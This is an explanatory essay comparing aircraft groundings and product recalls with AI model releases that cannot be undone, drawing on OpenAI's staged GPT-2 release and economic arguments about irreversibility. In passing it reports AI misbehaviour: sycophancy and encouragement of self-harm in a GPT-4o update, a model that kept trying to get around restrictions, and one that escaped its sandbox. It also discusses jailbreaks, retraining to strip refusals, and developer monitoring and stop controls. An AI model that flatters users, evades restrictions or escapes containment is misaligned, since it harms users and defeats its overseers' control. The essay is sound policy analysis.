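# Recalls, groundings and shutdown orders compared with AI model releases that cannot be undone

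## What it takes to withdraw a technology after release

Governments can often stop the use of a dangerous product long after people have bought it. Aviation regulators ground aircraft, nuclear regulators order reactors to shut down, and carmakers recall cars for repair, sometimes on an authority's orders. Similarly, a developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can switch off a model that the public has already downloaded.

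On 8 November 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent an emergency order to all known American owners and operators of the Boeing MD-11, a three-engined jet. An engine and the pylon joining it to the wing had broken away from one during takeoff. No MD-11 could legally fly again until its operator had inspected it and made any repairs using an FAA-approved method. Six days later the agency extended the ban to the MD-10 and DC-10, which have similar engine mounts. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) estimates that the ban covered 167 aircraft on the US register.

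In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If OpenAI deleted the page, the copies people have already downloaded would still work. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the model to do harm, and that the company would have no means of adding protections or revoking access.

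### Withdrawal, recall, grounding and rollback

Withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means reaching the copies already distributed and repairing them, disabling them or taking them back. A shop withdraws a faulty heater by clearing it from its shelves, but a recall is needed to deal with the heaters already in people's homes.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction for AI. A withdrawal is a measure to keep an AI system in the supply chain off the market. A recall is a measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it, however few copies of a downloadable model the measure reaches. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so on a literal reading a recall would not cover a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home.

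A grounding order bars aircraft of a given type from flying until a stated condition is met. The owner keeps the aircraft and loses only permission to fly it. The FAA grounded the MD-11 through an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying aircraft that share an unsafe condition. It used an emergency order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. Under that order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. MD-11 owners knew what would end their ban, but 737 MAX operators had no list of repairs to complete and had to wait for the FAA to decide that the emergency was over.

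Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. It is mostly a software practice, but airlines used it in late 2025, when a directive required them to return many Airbus A320-family jets to older flight-control software. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Because users reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers, this one change ended both the supply and the use of the faulty version at the same time.

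### Hosted models and published weights

An AI model's weights are a long series of numbers that determine its output for a given input. The developer produces them by training the model on a great many examples, which is the slow and expensive part. Once the weights are published, anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and pass it on, according to a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that President Biden ordered in 2023. Copying the weights takes no special skill. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, as about 405 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

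With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a contracted cloud company controls, and users receive only the output, through a website or their own software. This lets the host use the controls listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which include monitoring, usage limits, updated safeguards, cutting off access and, at the extreme, discontinuing the model. The host loses all of these controls over any copy that someone has downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model can restrict or block access in theory. In practice, someone still has to notice the problem and decide to act.

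An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an open-source model, whose developer also releases other essential parts, such as the training data and code, under terms that let people use and change them freely. The distinction hardly matters for a recall, because the weights alone are enough to keep a model running.

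Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It does not require the stronger model's weights, so abilities can spread even from a model that has never left its developer's servers. Distilled models keep working after the original is switched off, and some are small enough to run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues mention examples distilled from R1, a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

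Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models, but the host of a model can respond to a new jailbreak by changing the safeguards for every user. People who have the weights need jailbreaks less, because they can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

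Iterative deployment means releasing successive models to the public and using what developers learn to correct them and the next ones. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same cycle as post-deployment monitoring, in which developers and governments track how a model performs, collect feedback and make improvements. With open weights, the developer can make those improvements only to the copies it controls.

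### Four conditions for a complete recall

A recall reaches every unit only if someone detects the fault, someone can find the units, someone has the power to stop or change them, and users have a remedy or a substitute.

Problems are easier to detect in aviation than in AI, because crashes are hard to miss and professionals investigate them. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, once wreckage and satellite tracking had shown similarities with the first. Detection can still be slow. The MD-11 investigation has turned to a cracked structural part that Boeing had warned operators about in 2011, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. The host of an AI model can look for abuse in its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it or trace a particular misuse to its source, according to Tse, Galeev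 and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that publication lets outside researchers examine a model directly, and more examiners may find more flaws. Openness therefore probably helps people find a model's flaws but makes it harder to find out how someone has used it.

Aircraft and model files differ most in how easily they can be found. The FAA could write to every known owner because aircraft have registrations. Nobody keeps a register of model weights, and download counts are a poor substitute because one person may download the same file twenty times and one download may supply a whole company. Files can also spread without passing through a site that counts downloads. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator, which NTIA gives as an example of distribution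 beyond any one party's control. NTIA expects takedown requests to have more effect on large models than on small ones, because large models tend to run in commercial data centres. Running Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, according to Solaiman and colleagues, so most people who want to use it will rent machines.

Withdrawing a technology also takes legal power. US law lets the head of the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately, and an airline that had ignored the 737 MAX order could have lost its operating certificate. The order bound US airlines everywhere and every operator in US territory. Elsewhere the decision belonged to other regulators, but an aircraft outside one country's ban still has to land somewhere, and the regulator there can ground it. Model weights face no similar check when they cross borders. They also come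 from many jurisdictions. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, the largest share of any country. Licences are a weak substitute for legal power. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

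The last condition is a remedy. An authority can ground an aircraft before a repair exists, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but the grounding burdens the aircraft's users and anyone who relies on them until it can be repaired. The first MD-11s to return to service waited about six months. FedEx began flying some of its MD-11 freighters again on 10 May 2026, after the FAA had approved Boeing's inspection and repair procedures, according to Air Data News' *FedEx resumes MD-11 cargo operations after FAA approval*. The developer of a hosted model may simply be able to restore an earlier version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues observe that it helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

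Most recalls rely on the owner wanting the repair. Airlines want their engines to stay on, and drivers want working brakes. But someone who uses an AI model to write malicious software sees a missing safeguard as an advantage, and so has reason to keep the faulty version.

A partial recall may do much less for an AI model than for a car, because models can be copied. If a carmaker repairs eight in ten faulty cars, only a fifth of them remain faulty. But people can make as many new copies of a model as they want from a single surviving one, so a recall that erased nine-tenths of the files might make almost no difference to who could obtain the model a month later.

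Here is how six technologies do on the four conditions:

| Technology | Fault detected? | Units findable? | Power to stop or change them? | Remedy or substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually, after a wait |
| Reactor | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Car | Usually | Mostly | Partly: owners must cooperate | Yes |
| Hosted model | Often | Yes | Yes | Usually |
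| Open-weight model | Sometimes | No | No | Only if holders want it |
| Distilled copy | Rarely | Rarely | Only its own host, if any | Only if its maker offers one |

The reactor rates well because it stays in one place under one licence, and other power stations can usually replace its electricity. The hosted model's good ratings last only as long as its weights stay secret. If the weights leak, as those of a Meta language model did in March 2023, the hosted model moves to the row below.

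### Learning from a permanent release

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but a developer that has published them cannot go back to being the only host. Iterative deployment developed alongside hosted release, where a developer can fix a mistake within days. After the weights are published, people can still learn a great deal from what goes wrong and build better models and defences, but the original model stays in circulation. This leaves open whether it makes sense to learn from deployment when the deployment is permanent.

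Supporters of iterative deployment would keep releasing, watching and correcting, because real use reveals faults that testing misses. Those who want proof first, including Özcan and colleagues, would let developers publish advanced weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Defenders of open release would publish weights even though nobody can recall them, because they value the benefits of openness and judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Advocates of staged release would widen access in steps, each with its own prior approval, so that problems can appear while there is still time to stop.

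## The case for releasing, watching and correcting

OpenAI has practised some form of iterative deployment since 2019, starting with a model whose weights it gave away. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, online impersonation and mass-produced spam. Because of these concerns, OpenAI published only a much smaller version.

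OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 one size at a time, a method it called staged release. The versions had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to large language models.

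Between releases, OpenAI looked for harm by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who knew little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. At one of them, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, researchers retrained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI still released the largest version, because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and thought motivated people could build such a model without its help. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had already done so.

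Each of these releases was permanent, so all OpenAI could still decide was whether to publish the next size.

### Why release early and in small steps

The argument for iterative deployment starts from the limits of testing. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If a million people then each have one conversation with the model, about ten of them will encounter it. This calculation overstates how well testing works, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, and real users ask for things that no tester thought of.

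OpenAI's existing tests did not reveal that a model built to work alone for long periods often kept trying to get around restrictions, where earlier models had stopped. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". But only its own staff were using the model at the time, so the episode is better evidence for learning from real use than for public release. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a closer example of learning from public release, since its flattery came to light after the public already had it.

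Releasing AI in small steps is supposed to keep each surprise small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. In the first, AGI arrives suddenly, so today's weaker systems are useful mainly as practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities call for. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

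The GPT-2 releases show what a small step can look like. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size had added about a fifth of a point, and OpenAI gave that small gain as a reason to release the full model. But the score measured one ability that the company already knew to look for, and a model that improves only slightly on existing tests can improve a lot at something nobody has measured. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its 2025 account, which calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

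Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that researchers would use the time to reduce the risk of misuse, and that the public would get used to trusting text a little less. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI says that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and daily life carried on much as before. That looks like successful adaptation, but OpenAI also says that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. If so, life may have carried on partly because people hadn't noticed the progress.

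The last step of the argument is that withholding a model does not stop its developer or rivals from training a stronger one. The public then misses the intermediate versions and meets the strong one without practice, which creates the sudden break that caution was meant to prevent. The argument works well against delaying release while development continues, but much less well against slowing training too.

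### Wildavsky and the victims of caution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general form of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies should handle the risks of new technology. He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new until they have shown that it will do no harm. He objected that much of the evidence about harm exists only after people have tried the thing, so a regulator who forbids every trial until there is proof of safety also blocks the means of getting that proof.

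He also insisted that forbidding trials harms people. Everyone can see who is injured by a new drug, but nobody can name the patients who die because a useful drug arrives five years late, so they are not represented at hearings. Wildavsky thought that the same technology usually brings both benefits and dangers, so a rule strict enough to keep out all the dangers will also keep out protections. Even GPT-2 had modest benefits. By the end of 2019 people were using it to correct grammar, complete computer code and write poetry.

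Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, or preventing predicted harms, from resilience, the ability to cope with harms nobody predicted. He thought anticipation made sense where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Elsewhere he preferred many small trials run by many different people, with resources in reserve for recovering from failures.

This reasoning depends on an unstated premise that errors are small and correctable. Wildavsky knew the objection from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who opposed nuclear power. Goodin held that trial and error is appropriate only where people can expect the errors to be small and can recognise and correct them in time. Making the trials small helps meet the first requirement but not the second, because even a small trial can be impossible to stop, as each release of GPT-2 was. A later section covers whether the premise holds for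 models with published weights.

### What OpenAI changed between 2019 and 2026

OpenAI's 2025 account attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the older view that the company had since given up. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped write the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage maintained that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment. He also feared that the new account pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

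Brundage seems to be right about the history. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was using findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones, which amounts to iterative deployment. OpenAI's written rules on the burden of proof are stricter than Brundage feared. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model that reaches a danger threshold called High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the next threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI judges its own compliance. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

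OpenAI's emphasis shifted in 2026, as its models grew harder to contain. In August it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month OpenAI held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

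By then OpenAI was asking for evidence before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

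OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's own code, and their experience informs the decision on public release. After release, the company also investigates users' past activity across accounts for misuse and attempts at distillation. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before each move to a wider stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

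In 2019, each step of OpenAI's staged release was a larger model, which the public received permanently. In 2026, each step gives a larger group of people access to the same model, and OpenAI can withdraw it at any stage. For research work, it has built a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. The absence of observed misuse counted in favour of releasing GPT-2, but under the 2026 rules a lack of good evidence for safety counts against a release.

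In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they now want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as requiring safeguards before each step up. That is still iterative deployment, but with far more proof in advance than the 2025 account required.

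### When the trial cannot be ended

Most of the 2026 version of the doctrine assumes that the developer runs the model. OpenAI's July statement makes this explicit by listing the ability to pause or roll back among the things that must accompany testing. When the weights are public, defenders of iterative deployment need another reason to release the model.

One reason is that developers can apply lessons from one model to the next. OpenAI could use what it learned from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 when deciding about the 355-million-parameter version, and likewise for the larger ones. On this view, trial and error corrects the sequence of models, and a single faulty model is acceptable. The lessons also help people outside the company. OpenAI published a large set of GPT-2's outputs so that researchers could learn to detect machine-written text, and it later released a detector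 that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. These lessons don't help anyone the faulty model harms in the meantime, so the argument depends on that harm staying small.

Early open models were weak, which made releasing one permanently a low-risk experiment. GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and did worse on technical ones, and using it to produce propaganda reliably still took a good deal of human supervision. Developers learned a lot from its release about publication, monitoring and working with outside researchers. But in February 2019 OpenAI could not be sure how low the risk was, so it withheld the larger versions. Even at the end of the staged release, it acknowledged that its monitoring of public forums could miss states and sophisticated criminals.

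A staged release can also fail before developers have finished learning from it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, and that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

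The argument that a model is too weak to do much harm gets harder to make as models improve, and OpenAI does not apply it to every model. In its 2025 account, OpenAI asks anyone who shares the weights of increasingly capable models to consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify them. It ran tests of that kind before it published gpt-oss. For models whose risks might outweigh their benefits, it suggests giving access only to trusted users, deploying the model in constrained settings, or releasing tools the AI has made instead of the AI itself. The developer can keep the weights under any of these options.

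## The case for proof before a release that cannot be undone

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still decide later whether to publish them, but publishing them ends that choice. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this kind of choice, and their method supports asking for stronger evidence before a permanent release than before a reversible one.

### The value of leaving a choice open

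The method comes from decisions about wild land. An analyst judging a proposed dam would usually compare the expected benefits of building it with those of leaving the valley alone, and choose the larger. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this comparison is biased towards building when the change is permanent and people will know more later. Nobody can restore a flooded valley, but people who leave it alone can still build the dam in ten years, when they may know whether the valley's plants contain a useful medicine. Arrow and Fisher called the value of being able to act on later knowledge quasi-option value.

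The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. It holds that someone who expects to learn more before choosing again should commit to less today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, and participants' choices strongly supported it.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is certain, but the forest may hold valuable genetic information. After one period of waiting, preserving the forest gives a total of 320 if the information is valuable and 60 if it isn't, while farming gives 140 either way. Waiting therefore lets people keep the forest if the information is valuable and clear it if it isn't, whereas clearing it today gives up any chance of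 the 320.

Fisher (1997) proved in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that learning the truth before choosing is never worth less than choosing without that knowledge. The result is E[max(a, b)] ≥ max(E[a], E[b]), where a and b are the uncertain values of two actions and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left side is the average value when people learn the truth and then pick the better action in each case, and the right side is the average value when they have to pick one action for all cases. The result doesn't assume risk aversion, so it applies to bold developers as well as timid ones.

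### An illustrative release

The numbers in this example are made up to show the reasoning. Suppose a developer could permanently publish a model. The release has a 0.9 probability of turning out well, with a benefit of 10, and a 0.1 probability of turning out badly, with a harm of 60. Waiting one period gives up 2 in benefits and reveals which case holds. If the release would be harmful, the developer does not publish the weights.

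| Choice | If the release is good (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, permanently | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Publish now, with a recall that limits the loss to 6 | 10 | −6 | 8.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 8 | −62 | 1 |

Even without a recall, publishing now gains 3 on average, so a developer that asked only whether the benefits exceed the risks would publish. But waiting gains more than twice as much on average, because the developer still gets nearly all of the benefit in the good case and avoids the loss of 60 in the bad one. If a recall could limit that loss to 6, it would be better to publish immediately and fix what goes wrong than to wait.

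Economists measure the quasi-option value here in two ways. Fisher subtracts the value of waiting without learning from the value of waiting and learning, which gives 7 − 1 = 6, the expected loss that the knowledge prevents (a tenth of 60). The OECD instead subtracts the value of the best choice available today, which gives 7 − 3 = 4 because it also deducts the 2 lost by delaying.

In the same example, suppose the chance of harm is no longer fixed at one in ten. Waiting means a loss of 2 but avoids the expected loss from publishing now, so publishing now is better only when that expected loss is below 2. If the possible loss is 60, the chance of harm has to be under one in 30. If a recall would limit the loss to 6, the chance only has to be under one in three. A permanent release therefore needs much more evidence of safety, because a developer that can recall its model can accept ten times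 the chance of harm that one without a recall can, even if the models are identical.

Publishing now would be the better choice if a recall kept the loss below 20, even if it failed to prevent a third of the harm. OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update was a correction of this kind, made with little loss.

The size of the possible loss is the hardest number to estimate, though some harm is already visible. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far, because the lack of such misuse so far is some evidence about models as strong as those already published. It is much weaker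 evidence about stronger models, and without routine testing for dangerous abilities, people may find out that a model was too dangerous only after someone has misused it.

### What the waiting has to teach

Waiting is a mistake if the developer learns nothing from it. In the example, waiting is then worth only 1, less than publishing today. So anyone who asks a developer to wait should be able to name the question they want answered during the delay and the test that will answer it.

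The test can be far from perfect and still justify waiting. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but catches only some harmful models. Waiting is then worth 1 plus 6 times the share it catches. If it catches half of them, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than publishing now. The break-even point is a third. "Proof" can therefore fall well short of certainty, provided that what the test misses is reported honestly and the developer would act on a bad result.

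A more serious difficulty is that we may learn some facts only from the release itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company can find out whether there is enough oil only by drilling. When the act is the only way to learn, the case for doing at least some of it gets stronger. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

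Fisher and Hanemann thought that such cases were less common than critics supposed, because people can usually study a project's environmental cost without building it. For instance, a biologist can test a forest's plants for medicines while the forest is still standing. They treated the matter as a factual question to settle case by case.

AI models fall somewhere between the oil well and the forest. Developers can learn in advance what an attacker could make a model do by attacking it themselves, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. Laboratory tests cannot show what many thousands of strangers will do with the weights over several years, though people's use of the model through the developer's servers may reveal part of it.

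When the only way to learn what an action will do is to take it, it usually makes sense to do as little as will give an answer. An oil company, for example, drills one exploratory well before it builds a platform. A developer can't limit a release of model weights in the same way, because if it gives the file to a few hundred people, it has to trust every one of them not to pass it on. The nearest equivalent is to release a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, though the results may not apply to a stronger one.

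### Delay is irreversible too

The most common objection is that holding a model back also causes permanent losses. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The patients in Wildavsky's argument who die waiting for a delayed drug are lost as permanently as those killed by a harmful one. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's publication of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the strongest of its day. A year's delay would have deprived them of a year of that work.

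Taken literally, a rule against risking irreversible harm would therefore forbid every option, so it could not guide a decision. It would forbid publishing a model, because criminals might misuse it, and withholding it, because a cure or defence might then come too late.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning avoids this problem because it accepts that an irreversible act can be the right one. Quasi-option value is only one of the costs to weigh against the act's benefits. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a kind of tax on the irreversible choice, and a good enough project is still worth doing after the tax. If the chance of harm in the example were one in 100, publishing permanently today would be worth 9.3 and waiting only 7.9.

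The objection also fails to distinguish an irreversible loss from an irreversible decision. A developer that waits a year permanently loses that year's benefits but can still decide whether to publish, whereas one that publishes today gets those benefits but can't reverse the decision. The example already counts the benefits lost by waiting, at 2 per period, so the comparison is fair as long as that figure is accurate.

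The figure limits how long anyone can reasonably demand proof. If the evidence took three periods to arrive, waiting would be worth 3, the same as publishing at once, and if it took longer, waiting would be worth less. A demand for proof that no developer could ever satisfy amounts to a ban, and its supporters would have to defend it as a ban.

Waiting can also make the underlying danger worse. The OECD gives climate change as an example. Governments can't recover money they have spent on cutting emissions, which is a reason to wait for better science, but the planet goes on warming while they wait. The same could happen with open-weight AI if attackers had strong models from elsewhere while defenders were still waiting for theirs. The harm from delay would then grow over time, and publishing could become the better choice.

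Sunstein contrasts option value with another meaning of irreversible harm, taken from environmental ethics, in which some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind and no gain elsewhere makes up for them. Someone who wants proof before release could also appeal to this meaning, but would have to show that misuse of a model threatens such a loss. The argument from option value needs only the plainer facts that nobody can recall released copies and that people can learn something useful before release.

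*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later. A company that must launch a product this quarter or run out of money is in roughly that position, but the people who would bear the harm have no reason to share its hurry.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

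So far the example has had one developer, but several companies can often publish models of about the same strength, and a single release makes such a model available to everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects them all. Each member honestly estimates whether the step would do good, and some estimates come out too high. Because the member with the highest estimate acts, the group acts too often, even if everyone means well and the estimates are right on average. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and one of their examples is gene drives, which can spread an altered gene through a whole wild population.

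Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer mistakenly publishes about 16% of the time and holds back the other 84%. The chance that four developers all hold back is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about 50%. With ten developers it falls to about 18%, so at least one publishes the harmful model more than four times out of five.

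The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but they probably aren't. Companies read the same research and run many of the same public tests, so ten developers' judgements may amount to only three or four independent ones. That weakens the curse, but it also means a flaw in a shared test could mislead all of them at once.

The unilateralist's curse affects reversible acts too, but Bostrom and colleagues expect it to be milder there, causing mostly wasted effort and harm done before anyone notices. If the most optimistic developer offers its model only through its own servers, it can later withdraw the model, or a government can order it to. Once it publishes the weights, neither can undo the release, even if its rivals were right to hold back.

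A careful developer can correct for this by asking what it would mean if no one else wanted to publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much the threshold for acting should rise in a model where proposals are good as often as they are bad. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. So the evidence a developer needs depends partly on how many others could publish the same thing.

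Groups have sometimes agreed to pause risky work. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers, and they resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The economics supports this kind of pause, which demands evidence and has an end date.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history seems to favour people who acted alone, which is the best objection to their own view. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online response, cites their admission as a reason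 to welcome unilateral action. Ellsberg's leak was as permanent as any release of weights, so permanence alone isn't a sufficient argument against a release. The argument against publishing the model in the worked example is that publication is permanent, the possible loss is six times the size of the gain, and a fairly short wait would show which to expect.

AI developers have no arrangement like the microbiologists'. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and published it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those releases did not override a decision by OpenAI to withhold its model, since OpenAI had decided to publish too.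 But a developer that compares its model with those already available relies on the judgement of whoever published before it, including the least careful. A demand for proof that binds only the cautious companies would delay their releases and leave everyone else free to publish.

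## The case for releasing weights although they cannot be recalled

Defenders of open release accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they deny that this should put the burden of proof on the publisher. On 24 July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, asked US policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid restricting them prematurely. Their open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), later had more than 270 signatories by Microsoft's count.

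The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they argued that defenders need models they can run and adapt themselves, similar in strength to the advanced AI that attackers already use. They also thought that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

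### Publication as the default

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, defends open weights in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). The developer trains and publishes a model, a site such as Hugging Face distributes it, a company builds it into a product, and someone uses the product. If the model causes harm, Buytaert would hold each of them responsible for the decisions they control. For example, a model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if whoever built the product allowed it.

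Buytaert used to want a software regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. He now thinks cars are a better comparison, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Governments set safety standards for cars and license drivers, and many US states make bars liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

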